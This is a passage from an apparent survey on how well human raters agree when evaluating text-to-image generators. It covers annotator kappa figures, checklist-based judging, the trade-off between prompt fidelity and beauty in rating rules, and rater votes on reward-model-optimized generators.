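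Annotators agreed less on statements that the prompt negated, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.73 for the rest. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that negation is harder for people too, but the annotators never had to answer a negative question. If a prompt called for a bench that was not wooden, the form still asked whether the bench was wooden. Agreement may instead have been higher on the affirmative items because many of them were easier. The benchmark has as many positive statements as negated ones, yet the comparison includes 2,249 affirmative items and only 523 negated ones. Roughly 1,700 of the affirmative items are therefore probably questions about whether an object is present, which are easier than questions about its material or position.

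Small disagreements also add up over a whole prompt. The annotators answered about 4.6 questions per image, so if disagreements were independent, all three would agree on every question for only about 47% of images. An image passes only if it satisfies every part of the prompt. On this overall verdict, the kappa between one annotator and the majority of the other two was 0.66.

A program can do some of this checking. Elfatairy and colleagues built one from models that find objects, estimate their depth and recognize colors and materials. Its verdicts matched the majority of three annotators with a kappa of 0.72. It passed 46 images that the majority had rejected and failed 31 that the majority had accepted, together 13% of the images. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the program more reliable than a person, because each person was compared with only two others, whose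 majority is a noisier target than the majority of three.

In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four ways of asking raters how well an image matched its prompt. Some raters gave the image a single score. Others judged the prompt word by word, answered questions about its parts, or chose which of two images matched it better. On one set of prompts, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), averaged over four generators, was 0.76 for the word-by-word judgments, 0.66 for the questions, 0.64 for the single score and 0.45 for the choice between two images.

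Raters who agree fairly well about the parts of a prompt can still disagree about which image matches the whole prompt better. One image may have the right number of cats and the other the right color of sofa, with nothing in the prompt to show which matters more. Some pairs may also have been too close to rank, which would lower agreement on any criterion.

Prompts that are hard to judge apparently caused only a little of the disagreement. Wiles and colleagues give two examples. One mentions a bottle of Irn-Bru, which a rater may never have seen, and the other asks for "a futuristic sculpture", which is a matter of opinion. They set aside the prompts with the most disagreement, leaving 531 of about 1,000 in one set and 725 of about 1,000 in the other. Alpha for choices between images rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 in the first set and from 0.49 to 0.54 in the second.

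Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected more ratings for *EvalMuse-40K* when annotators disagreed widely. Three trained annotators scored how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5, and marked whether each element of the prompt was present. If the highest and lowest scores differed by two points or more, additional annotators scored the image, up to six in total, and the final label was the average score. Han and colleagues report that scores differed by less than one point for 75% of images. On a whole-number scale, that would mean the scores were identical, so they probably mean at most one point.

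Averaging raters' scores is reasonable when a criterion is a matter of degree, but it makes little sense when the criterion is a matter of fact. Suppose a prompt asks only for a cat, and the image shows a small one half hidden behind a curtain. Three annotators find it and score the image 5, while three miss it and score the image 1. The average of 3 would be wrong whether or not the cat was there, so someone should check the image again.

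### Agreement about preference and beauty

Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, measured agreement on a broader preference. Three annotators compared each pair of eight-image sets for the same prompt, using a five-point scale to indicate which set they would rather show to colleagues who needed a picture for a presentation. Fleiss' kappa was 0.57 when the prompts were short photo captions, 0.58 when they were long descriptions of photos, and 0.33 when they came from users of an image generator.

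Length doesn't explain the low figure, since the long descriptions averaged 43 words and the users' prompts only 12. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that the users asked for more specific qualities, such as a certain vibe or style, which people judge differently. The number of ties fits this explanation. When two of the systems competed on the users' prompts, 12% of the results were ties, compared with 26% for the short captions, and annotators more often rated one set "much better". Indifferent annotators would have declared more ties, so many of them seem to have had real preferences that conflicted.

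The choice of prompts may also have lowered agreement, since raters agree most easily about bad failures. Arabzadeh and colleagues kept a user's prompt only if users had liked at least one image from each of two systems, so neither system was likely to fail badly on it.

Parthasarathy and colleagues asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare images on beauty, style, artifacts, anatomy, composition, the presence of requested objects and overall quality. Because only one person judged each pair of images, the team had to calculate Krippendorff's alpha from the ratings of each generator. Alpha here measures whether raters favored the same generators, not whether they agreed about the same image. It was lower for style and artifacts than for the other criteria. The team attributes this to having fewer ratings for those two, because many raters marked them as not relevant.

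They also compared some of the researchers' ratings with those of college students. Cohen's kappa between the groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the criterion.

The largest set of judgments by criterion comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their annotators judged 918,315 pairs of images on beauty, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality, with three annotators per pair. Zhang and colleagues report how accurately their reward model, MPS, predicted the pooled judgments, but not how often the annotators agreed. Accuracy is still informative, because a model can't predict judgments that are mostly noise or purely private taste.

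MPS predicted 83.9% of the judgments of beauty and the same percentage of the judgments of how well images matched their prompts. If beauty were entirely personal, pooled votes about it should have been much harder to predict. Accuracy was 85.2% for detail but only 74.2% for overall quality, perhaps because people who agree on each criterion weigh the criteria differently.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. HPS and HPS v2 are different models, but the paper gives them accuracies within 0.01 points of each other on all four criteria, which looks like a copying error. Zhang and colleagues had also disqualified trainee annotators who often disagreed with the majority, and 198 of the original 210 remained.

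The table collects the agreement figures. Where it gives two, they come from two sets of prompts.

| Study | What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfatairy and colleagues | Whether each object, property or relation is there | Fleiss' kappa | 0.72 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Match, word by word | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 and 0.69 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Match, by questions about the prompt | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 and 0.73 |
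| Wiles and colleagues | Match, as a single score | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Which of two images matches better | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 and 0.49 |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Which set is better, photo captions and descriptions | Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 and 0.58 |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Which set is better, users' prompts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.33 |
| Parthasarathy and colleagues | Seven criteria, researchers compared with students | Cohen's kappa | 0.34 to 0.70 |

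The factual questions near the top have higher agreement figures, as the view predicts, but differences between studies account for some of the gap. Two people are more likely to give the same answer to a yes-or-no question than to pick the same point on a five-point scale. When Arabzadeh and colleagues ignored the difference between "somewhat better" and "much better", kappa for the users' prompts rose from 0.33 to 0.41. The studies also differed in their images and in the training their raters had. People who have practiced with the researchers' definitions will agree more than people who haven't.

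Only the rows from Wiles and colleagues come from a single study with one set of generators, and they compare ways of asking about the match with the prompt but include no figure for beauty. The pilot study by Otani and colleagues did compare two criteria, but it found the opposite pattern, with raters agreeing less about the match with the prompt than about whether the image looked real. This may be partly because the question about the match covered the whole prompt at once.

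### Noticing an artifact and minding it

An extra finger is a matter of fact, like a missing cat, but it changes a rater's choice only if the rater notices it and minds. Suppose one image is more beautiful than another but contains a six-fingered hand. If 60% of raters notice the hand, and 70% of those mind enough to reject the image, then 42% of raters reject it. The result would be the same if everyone noticed and 42% minded, or if 42% noticed and all of them minded.

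A researcher could separate these cases by circling the sixth finger after the raters have chosen, and asking them to choose again. If everyone had already noticed it, the votes should stay at 42%. If only 60% had noticed, and the others mind extra fingers just as often, rejections should rise to 70%. The remaining 30% of raters have then seen the error and prefer the image anyway, and counting the fingers again won't change their minds. (A circle also hints that the researcher cares about the hand, so a control group should see a circle around something harmless.)

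Whether a judgment about an artifact has a right answer depends on what raters are asked. One careful person can establish whether a hand has six fingers, but whether the extra finger spoils the picture is a matter of taste and may depend on where the picture will appear. An anatomy teacher can't use the image, but someone who wants a phone background may not care.

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Three annotators examined each image and marked a point wherever they saw an artifact or something implausible. Each point stood for a disk whose radius was a twentieth of the image's height, so a few points could cover a badly drawn arm. The annotators also marked places where the image didn't match the prompt, and selected the words in the prompt that the image got wrong.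 They then scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

Liang and colleagues then averaged the three annotators' disks into one map per image, so the more annotators marked a spot, the more strongly it appears. A faint spot that only one annotator marked could be a subtle error that the other two overlooked, or an oddity that they didn't consider an error.

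When three annotators searched 995 test images for artifacts, at least one of them marked an artifact in all but 69. Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen between images like these without being asked to look for flaws, and many probably never noticed the ones the annotators marked. PickScore, a model trained on those users' choices, had a correlation of only 0.01 with the annotators' plausibility scores, although it may simply be bad at detecting artifacts.

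The three annotators gave the same score to about 25% of images and scores within one point of each other to about 85%. Chance alone would produce a fair amount of this agreement. If 40% of all scores were 3, 20% each were 2 and 4, and 10% each were 1 and 5, three people drawing scores at random from that mix would agree exactly 8% of the time and be within one point 41% of the time. The annotators did much better than that, but "within one point" is a lenient test on a five-point scale.

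People can also agree that something is wrong but mark different places. Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the maps, and its predictions correlated with the annotators' marks at 0.56 for artifacts but only 0.21 for mismatches with the prompt. They suspect that the marks for mismatches are noisier, partly because it is unclear how to mark a missing object. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes an image with one cat too few and an extra dog. Most annotators marked the dog in the foreground, but someone who marked an empty patch of floor could have had the same complaint.

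Training should make people better at noticing errors, and it may also make them mind errors more. The comparison between AI researchers and students is indirect evidence about this, since the researchers have presumably seen many generated images and know where they tend to go wrong. But the kappas of 0.34 to 0.70 cover all the criteria, so the kappa for artifacts could be anywhere in that range. The students may have differed from the researchers in taste as well as experience.

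If trained and untrained viewers clearly differed, a developer would still have to choose between them. Trained annotators are better for counting a generator's errors because they miss fewer, but finding out how often errors bother customers requires people who look at pictures the way customers do. An error that only a specialist can find is still an error, but removing it may do little for anyone else.

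Studies also differ in what they count as an artifact. Liang and colleagues include distorted hands. Parthasarathy and colleagues told their raters that artifacts were stray sparkles and unrendered patches, and that deformed objects belonged under anatomy. Zhang and colleagues put distorted hands under detail, along with the quality of texture, hair and lighting. Two studies could therefore report quite different levels of agreement about "artifacts" even if their raters saw the same flaws.

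### Errors in pictures that aren't meant to look real

The standard for a generated photo is the real world, so a hand should normally have five fingers. Drawings and paintings have their own conventions. Many cartoon characters have four fingers on each hand, and a Cubist portrait may show both eyes on the same side of the nose. A melting clock is an error in a photo of a kitchen but right in a picture in the style of Salvador Dalí.

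If a generator makes a Cubist portrait with an ear in the middle of the forehead, a viewer can see where the ear is but can't tell from the picture alone whether it is an error. They also need to know how much distortion the style allows and how strictly the prompt's author wanted the image to follow that style. Two raters may disagree because one has seen more Cubist paintings, or because they imagine different intentions behind the prompt.

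Liang and colleagues selected mostly photorealistic images because these have more uses. Their agreement figures therefore come largely from pictures in which errors are easiest to define, and agreement might be lower for anime, watercolors and surrealist art.

Raters can also disagree about whether an image has the requested style. Parthasarathy and colleagues generated images in six styles (anime, art, Disney, Midjourney, realism and scenery) and asked a human evaluator whether each image matched a named style. The evaluator's answers agreed with the style used to generate the image 79% of the time. But the styles overlap, since an anime picture is also art and a realistic picture of a valley is also scenery. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable descriptions of the picture.

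A researcher can avoid part of the problem by asking raters to describe an image instead of judging it. Raters can count the fingers on a hand without considering whether the image is a cartoon or a photograph, but they have to consider the style to decide whether the hand is drawn wrongly. Descriptions alone don't identify which pictures have errors, but they show whether raters disagree about what is in the picture or about what the style permits.

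### What counts as "a few birds"

A critic can object that questions about ordinary prompts need interpretation too. If someone asks for "a few birds", one rater may accept two and another may expect at least four. They can agree on how many birds are in the image and still disagree about whether it follows the prompt. "In the style of" a painter is more ambiguous, since it could refer to the painter's colors, brushwork or favorite subjects. The critic would conclude that the answers to these supposedly factual questions depend on how people understand words, which varies between people much as taste does.

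Even a fully automatic check has such choices built into it. Elfatairy and colleagues' program needs a cutoff between red and orange, and a maximum distance at which two objects still count as near each other. The researchers set its thresholds using 140 images on which people had reached a clear majority. When two objects are at about the same depth, the program treats neither as in front, so the image passes for "not in front of" and fails for "in front of". Of the statements like "not in front of" or "not behind" that passed, 55.5% did so only because the program couldn't determine which object was closer. That rule is sensible, but someone who wanted one object clearly behind the other would call some of those passes failures.

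The best reply is that a checklist confines the dispute to a small part of the prompt. If raters are asked only whether an image matches "a few birds on a wire in the style of Hokusai", one who expected more birds and one who finds the colors wrong may both answer no, and their answers won't show that they had different reasons. A checklist would ask separately whether there are birds, how many there are, whether they are on a wire and whether the style is right. Nearly everyone should agree about the birds and the wire, which leaves the number and the style. The developer can settle the number by defining "a few" as three to six. That range is arbitrary, but it applies equally to every generator.

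Wiles and colleagues' figures support this reply. On both of their sets of prompts, raters agreed more when they judged individual words or answered a checklist of separate questions than when they gave one score for how well the image matched the prompt. The checklist raised agreement from 0.64 to 0.66 on one set and from 0.58 to 0.73 on the other, so the size of the gain depends on the prompts.

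The wording of the questions matters, at least when a model answers them. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, as substitutes for annotators. All eight agreed less with people when a question contained a negation, as in asking whether the bench was non-wooden. For one model, kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.50. It is safer to ask whether the bench is wooden and treat "no" as the correct answer.

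The checklist can also split the prompt badly or leave something out. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 divide each prompt into elements, and let annotators flag bad divisions and prompts that made no sense. But a list drawn only from the prompt will miss requirements that nobody thinks to state. People who ask for a portrait rarely specify five fingers on each hand, so the developer has to add a separate check for artifacts and decide what counts as an error in each style.

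Raters can agree about every item on a checklist and still disagree about which image is better, because the facts don't determine how much each item should count. For example, if a prompt asks for a certain number of birds on a wire, one image may have the right number of birds but no wire, while another has the wire but one bird too many.

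## Prompt fidelity against beauty: who sets the weights

The weight a rater gives to prompt fidelity, as against beauty, can decide which of two images they choose. Suppose image A shows every item the prompt asked for but scores only 0.5 for beauty, on a scale from 0 to 1. Image B shows 80% of the items and scores 0.8 for beauty. A rater who gives prompt fidelity a weight of $w$, and beauty the remaining $1-w$, arrives at these totals:

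$$\text{A}=w\times 1+(1-w)\times 0.5=0.5+0.5w,\qquad \text{B}=w\times 0.8+(1-w)\times 0.8=0.8$$

A wins only if $w$ exceeds 0.6. For any such pair, the threshold is the gap in beauty divided by the sum of the two gaps, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2).

If raters' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 40% choose A and 60% choose B, so two raters picked at random agree with probability $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$. That is barely better than chance, although they would all give the images the same scores for fidelity and beauty. If a researcher instructs everyone to use a weight of 0.5, they all choose B, and agreement rises to 100% without any change in their tastes.

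Real raters don't do this arithmetic, and some may reject any image with a missing item, however beautiful. But dataset builders have often specified in writing how raters should make the trade-off.

### The rules for HPD v2 and ImageReward

Wu and colleagues encouraged HPD v2's annotators to use their personal preferences, but gave them a rule for cases where beauty and prompt fidelity conflict. If one image is more attractive and better made, or the other is badly distorted or blurred, annotators should rank the better-looking image first even if the other matches the prompt better. For example, given a prompt for a cat with two horns, they should rank an image that shows elf ears instead of horns above one that is blurred and has serious structural faults. They should decide mainly by the prompt only when the images are about equally appealing.

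Under this rule, the annotator prefers B to A unless they consider 0.5 and 0.8 similar levels of beauty. No single value of $w$ can reproduce the rule, because prompt fidelity almost entirely determines the choice when the gap in beauty is small and barely affects it when the gap is large.

Xu and colleagues gave ImageReward's annotators a more flexible rule. It separates an image's match with the prompt from its harmlessness and its "fidelity", meaning that it looks realistic and attractive and has no errors. For most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness outrank the match. An image that clearly matches the prompt better can still rank first if it is only slightly worse on the other two and has no fault in a sensitive area, such as a malformed body. The annotation system also rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores for the individual images.

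They wrote all this down because, in their experience, one person can easily pick a favorite, but a group can hardly settle on common criteria over thousands of comparisons. They acknowledge that "a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets", but argue that raters can reach a consensus on images, especially when the criteria are objective.

Agreement reached this way partly measures how closely raters follow the rule. The size of this effect depends on how often the criteria conflict. Suppose they conflict on a quarter of pairs, and a rule raises agreement on those pairs from 52% to 90%. If raters agree on 85% of the other pairs with or without the rule, overall agreement rises from 77% to 86%. Neither team seems to have measured what its annotators would have chosen without the rule, so nobody can say how much of HPD v2's 78.1% agreement comes from it. A rule doesn't guarantee high agreement,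 since ImageReward's was 65.3%.

Screening raters strengthens the effect. Someone applying to rate images for ImageReward who consistently put prompt fidelity above beauty would have disagreed with the researchers on many test questions, and could have been rejected for weighting the two differently.

### Instructions in newer datasets

Ma and colleagues asked HPSv3's annotators to consider the match with the prompt, beauty and the coherence of the scene, but their published guidelines don't rank the three. The annotators' entrance test may have supplied an unwritten rule, however, because applicants were more likely to pass if they weighed the criteria as the professional artists did.

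*FOCUS* (2025), which concerns prompts with several subjects, puts prompt fidelity before beauty, the reverse of HPD v2's order. Fifty people each compared 40 pairs of images. They were instructed to choose the image that showed all the subjects correctly, and to go by visual preference only if both did equally well.

Other researchers ask about each criterion separately. For *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, annotators picked the best and worst of six images per prompt for following the text, then the best and worst for beauty. The instructions for beauty still bar an image with a collapsed structure from being picked as best, however attractive the rest of it is. For *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, separate groups of designers judged beauty and the match with the description.

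The rules give different answers for the pair of images at the start of this section:

| Instructions | Winner |
|---|---|
| HPD v2 | B |
| ImageReward | B, unless A matches the prompt clearly better and looks only slightly worse |
| HPSv3 | Left to the annotator |
| *FOCUS* | A, if one of the items missing from B is a subject |
| *HPSv3++* | A for following the text, B for beauty |

Asking raters about beauty and prompt fidelity separately avoids telling them how to weigh the two, but the developer still needs a weight to pick an overall winner. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), which tests a method for rewriting prompts, 15 annotators judged the same pairs for beauty and for consistency with the prompt. On a set of photo captions, one method won on beauty and another on consistency. On another set of prompts, the annotators often disagreed even about a single criterion,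 with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 for beauty and 0.43 for consistency.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which random groups of raters judge the same images under different rules for weighing prompt fidelity against beauty. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* repeated its comparisons without allowing ties, but this changes what undecided raters do and not how much the prompt should count. Dutta and colleagues found that ratings changed when they changed the stated purpose of an image, so changing the rule would probably affect ratings too.

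The missing experiment would be fairly simple. One group of raters would get HPD v2's rule, another the rule from *FOCUS*, and a third no rule. The images should include many pairs in which one image follows the prompt better and the other is prettier, because the rules give the same answer on most other pairs. Comparing how often each group chose the more faithful image would show how much the instructions changed their choices, and the third group's choices would show how people weigh the criteria without instructions.

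### Traces of the weights in people's choices

Existing data give some indirect evidence. An aesthetics predictor scores an image's beauty without considering the prompt, and CLIP scores how well the image fits the text. If a dataset's rule favors beauty, the aesthetics predictor should do relatively well at predicting its raters' choices. Wu and colleagues and Kirstain and colleagues report these accuracies:

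| Dataset | Written rule | Aesthetics predictor | CLIP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | Beauty first | 76.8% | 65.1% | 50% |
| ImageReward | Freedom from errors first, with exceptions | 57.4% | 57.1% | 50% |
| Pick-a-Pic | None | 56.8% | 60.8% | 56.8% |

The rules would produce this pattern. Beauty is the better guide to choices under HPD v2's rule, and useless for predicting what Pick-a-Pic's users chose for their own prompts. But the generators also differ. HPD v2's test includes several weak ones, whose failures probably score low on an aesthetics predictor, while Pick-a-Pic's images came from generators of more similar quality.

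A reward model trained on one dataset also does worse on the others. Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of model separately on Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and ImageReward. On Pick-a-Pic's test, the model trained on Pick-a-Pic scored 70.6%, and the other two both scored 64.4%. On each of the other two tests, the model trained on the matching dataset led by two or three points. Different weights on prompt fidelity and beauty could explain part of these gaps, as could differences in the prompts, images and raters.

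Parthasarathy and colleagues had one person judge each pair on every criterion and on overall quality, so their data allow a closer look at how individuals combine criteria. The overall rating correlated strongly with every criterion, including beauty, except the presence of the requested objects. The researchers suggest that people may care relatively little whether those objects are present.

Correlations can mislead about weights, though. Suppose raters weigh beauty and objects equally, but the images differ five times as much in beauty as in objects. If the two are independent, the overall rating correlates at 0.98 with beauty and only 0.20 with objects. Something similar may have happened here, since modern generators usually include the main objects. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model, rated images from the same dataset, its overall ratings correlated strongly with its ratings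 for objects. The images therefore seem to have differed enough in their objects to produce a strong correlation when a rater gave objects substantial weight.

Kirstain and colleagues found signs that people care about both prompt fidelity and beauty. They generated many images for each prompt and used different scorers to select the best one. These included an aesthetics predictor, which rates only beauty, and CLIP, which is trained only to match images with text. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the aesthetics predictor's 85.1% of the time, and to CLIP's 71.3% of the time.

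### How reward models acquire a weight

A reward model that produces a single score has to trade fidelity against beauty, even if nobody chose the rate. Kirstain and colleagues looked at cases where PickScore and CLIP disagreed and noticed that PickScore often scored the prettier image higher, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. PickScore learned from people who wrote the prompts themselves and had no written rule for weighing the two, so its weighting may match theirs. But beauty may also have been easier to learn than the many details specified in different prompts, in which case PickScore would give beauty more weight than those people did.

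The relative weights of prompt fidelity and beauty also depend partly on how many training comparisons come from each source. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on about 1.5 million comparisons, including 250,000 from HPD v2, 120,000 from ImageReward and 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic. Raters made some of these choices under a rule that put beauty first, some under that rule with exceptions, and some without a rule.

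The effect is easier to calculate for *HPSv3++*. In the first stage of training, its developers used 91,003 comparisons for following the text and 100,463 for beauty, and trained one score on both. Suppose pairs that set a faithful image against a prettier one are equally common in the two sets, with the faithful image winning in the first and the prettier one in the second. The model doesn't know which question the annotator answered, so its best prediction is that the faithful image wins with probability

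$$\frac{91{,}003}{91{,}003+100{,}463}\approx 0.475$$

With twice as many comparisons for following the text, the prediction would be 64%, and the faithful image would score higher. The developers would have reversed the model's ranking of the two images by buying more labels of one kind, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

The only human labels in the second stage were for beauty. The finished model predicted 88.1% of the judgments about following the text and 79.1% of those about beauty, but these separate tests don't show which image it scores higher when the two conflict. The developers mention such conflicts as a possible source of noise in the labels. Some of the resulting labels may be noise, but a rater who consistently prefers the faithful image is giving fidelity more weight than beauty.

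Prompts that ask for something unattractive give the clearest sign of a strong weight on beauty. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that reward models narrow artistic expression, tested HPSv3 on real artworks that are deliberately harsh or unpolished, using prompts that explicitly asked for those qualities. The paper compared each artwork with a clean image that missed the requested theme. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.90 points higher on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, and ignoring HPSv3's allowance for uncertainty, a lead of that size gives the clean image a 99.7% chance of being preferred. The clean images omitted more than a small detail, because the prompts requested a lack of conventional beauty.

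### Strict, neutral and open prompts

Perhaps no single weighting of prompt fidelity against beauty is right for every request. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" leaves nearly everything to the generator and may be pleased by a garden in the background, but the same garden would contradict a request for a spaceship "with no background."

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the Arena study of 2026, uses this distinction to decide when to penalize additions that the prompt didn't request. An AI model labels a prompt strict if it specifies the image closely, open if it is short or evocative enough to invite embellishment, and neutral if it falls in between. The spaceship prompt is strict and the cat prompt is open. A request for a Seattle scene in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry, including the Space Needle, a ferry and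 Pike Place Market, is neutral. Of 10,000 training prompts, the model labeled 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and failed to label 12.

For strict prompts, a second model checks the generated image against a list of questions, such as whether the background is right and whether there are prominent unrequested objects. The generator loses reward when its image fails these checks. The researchers label which prompts are strict because a penalty on every prompt would discourage legitimate choices, such as adding flowers to an Impressionist picture of a country road. In their AI-judged tests, applying the penalty only to strict prompts gave better results than applying it to every prompt.

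To check the labels, two of the researchers read 400 prompts and labeled them without seeing the classifier's answers:

| Researchers' label | Classifier: strict | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 21 | 1 |
| Neutral | 12 | 128 | 36 |
| Open | 8 | 11 | 83 |

The classifier's labels matched the researchers' on 77.8% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.66. The penalty depends only on whether a prompt is labeled strict, and on that they agreed 89.5% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 58%, so kappa for this distinction is about 0.75. The classifier missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers called strict, so the generator could add things to those images without penalty. It also labeled 20 other prompts strict, and for those the generator would lose reward for additions that the researchers considered acceptable.

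These figures measure how well the classifier reproduces the researchers' reading of a prompt, which may differ from what the prompt's author wanted. The person who typed "cat in red moccasins" may have pictured a cat on a plain white page. The study doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed before settling on a label, so it is unclear whether 77.8% is close to the best a classifier could do.

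One label for a whole prompt is also crude, because a designer may need the wording on a poster to be exact but welcome any background. For neutral prompts, the labelling model writes questions about explicit restrictions, but the study's formula applies the penalty only to strict prompts, so those questions have no effect.

The labels don't settle the choice between images A and B. The penalty applies only to unrequested additions, but B leaves out things the prompt requested. A separate checklist rewards requested content, and the preference score mostly reflects how attractive people find an image. Each has the same weight for strict prompts as for open ones.

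The researchers give each of these scores a weight of 1, and report that this works consistently with both generators they tuned. But they first divide each score by its spread within the current batch of images, so equal weights can favor either image depending on the batch. Suppose the preference score measures beauty, and the spread is 0.1 for fidelity and 0.3 for beauty. A's lead of 0.2 in fidelity then counts as 2 and its deficit of 0.3 in beauty counts as 1, so A wins. If the spreads are instead 0.2 and 0.1, the lead counts as 1 and the deficit as 3, so B wins.

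The checklist also sets weights, because it scores an image by the share of questions the image passes, which counts every question equally. For "five birds on a wire", the questions would be whether there are birds, whether there are five, whether there is a wire and whether the birds are on it. An image of six birds on a wire passes three of the four and scores higher than an image of five birds with no wire, which passes two, even if the person who wrote the prompt cared most about the number.

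A developer could learn the weight from the prompt's author by offering pairs of images on which the criteria conflict. An author who chooses A over B in the original example has a weight above 0.6. If they then switch to B when it shows 90% of the items instead of 80%, their weight is below 0.75. This range applies only to that request, since the same person may want accuracy in a diagram and beauty in a phone background.

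## Whether raters still disagree about over-optimized images

Two raters who weigh prompt fidelity and beauty differently can disagree about which of two decent images is better, but both may see that a generator got worse when its developer over-optimized it. If people generally agree about that, a developer can ask any careful group whether the tuning has gone too far, and it matters much less whose judgment is the gold standard.

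Raters seem to agree more when tuning has done more damage. They mostly reject images from a badly damaged generator. When the damage is slight, the published votes are close to even, which could mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that some people like the result and others dislike it.

### Agreement about pairs and agreement about generators

Raters can disagree about many pairs of images and still agree about which generator is better. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open generator, on prompts for colored shapes, because a program can check such images exactly. Three annotators compared the tuned generator's images with the original's on 200 prompts, 40 from each of five sets. On another 200 prompts, they compared two generators tuned on a different reward, only one of which had also trained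 on shapes.

Fleiss' kappa over all 400 pairs was only 0.49. But each annotator favored the generator trained on shapes in both comparisons and on every set of prompts, even where the difference was small. On one set of prompts that ask for lettering, the average win rate was 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%.

Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose every rater picks the better generator's image 60% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then make the same choice on 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But the probability that a rater picks the better generator's images more often overall is about 87% after 40 pairs and above 99% after 200.

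Adding up votes removes only the disagreement that comes from chance. If half of the raters pick the tuned generator's image 60% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, each rater's total over many votes will show a preference for or against it, but the combined total will stay near 50%, as if nobody had a preference.

The three annotators also saw the same images, so an unusually good batch from one generator would have swayed all of them. More importantly, the tuning in this study had improved the generators. The results show that people can agree about a generator while disagreeing about pairs of images, but they might disagree more when tuning makes a generator worse than when it makes one better.

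### Human votes on a generator that got worse

Xu and colleagues published an early record of a decline when they compared their own tuning method with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). In RAFT, a generator makes many images, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains the generator on the highest-scoring ones. The developer can then repeat the process with the new generator. Xu and colleagues ran three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward as the reward model, and had people compare the results with the original generator's images.

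| Round of RAFT | Win rate against the original, 466 users' prompts | Win rate against the original, 90 designed prompts | Lowest possible agreement, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 42.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 33.0% | 57% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 67% |

The last column gives the probability that two raters agree, calculated from each average win rate $p$ as $p^2+(1-p)^2$, ignoring ties and sampling error. Agreement is higher than this if raters split more evenly on some image pairs than on others.

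A win rate near 50% is compatible with any amount of disagreement, but a win rate of 21% means that two raters agree at least 67% of the time. Agreement would be that low only if raters split 21 to 79 on every pair. ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65.3% of ordinary pairs, so by the third round, raters probably agreed more about the damaged generator's images than they usually do.

The raters also judged the images from each round to be worse than those from the round before. They preferred second-round images to first-round ones in 22% of comparisons, and third-round images to second-round ones in 17%.

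Errors in ImageReward may not be the only cause of the decline. Xu and colleagues say that RAFT overfits as the rounds continue and is limited by the quality of the images it trains on. If a generator can't make a good image for a difficult prompt, even its highest-scoring image is a poor example to learn from. The raters followed ImageReward's written rules, which probably raised their agreement, but they still clearly recognized a badly damaged generator.

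### PAMELA's user study

Maerten and colleagues ran a newer test with FLUX.2 [dev], a much stronger generator, to see whether people would like images optimized with PAMELA's model of individual taste. A language model rewrote a prompt in 20 ways, the generator made an image from each version, and a reward model picked the best image. The language model then wrote 20 more versions based on the winner, for up to five rounds.

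The researchers did this with HPSv3, with Q-Align (a general image-quality scorer), and with PAMELA's model set to each of six users' tastes. Participants then chose between images made for the same original prompt, without knowing how each was made. The researchers converted 7,650 comparisons across 18 prompts into Elo-style scores.

| How the image was optimized | Score | Implied win rate against the original |
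|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, for another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Not optimized | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The 27-point gap between the first two rows means that viewers preferred the image optimized for them to one optimized for somebody else about 54% of the time. The 57-point gap between the original and the image optimized for HPSv3 means that they preferred the original about 58% of the time. In this study, then, the average preference for the original over HPSv3's image was a little stronger than the average preference for personalized images.

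Rewriting the prompts can't explain the low scores by itself, because the same procedure gave better images than the original when PAMELA's model picked them. The difference must come from which images each reward model scores highly. Maerten and colleagues describe a generic, oversaturated "AI look" in the images picked by HPSv3 and Q-Align, and say that Q-Align's also became less realistic and followed the prompt less well.

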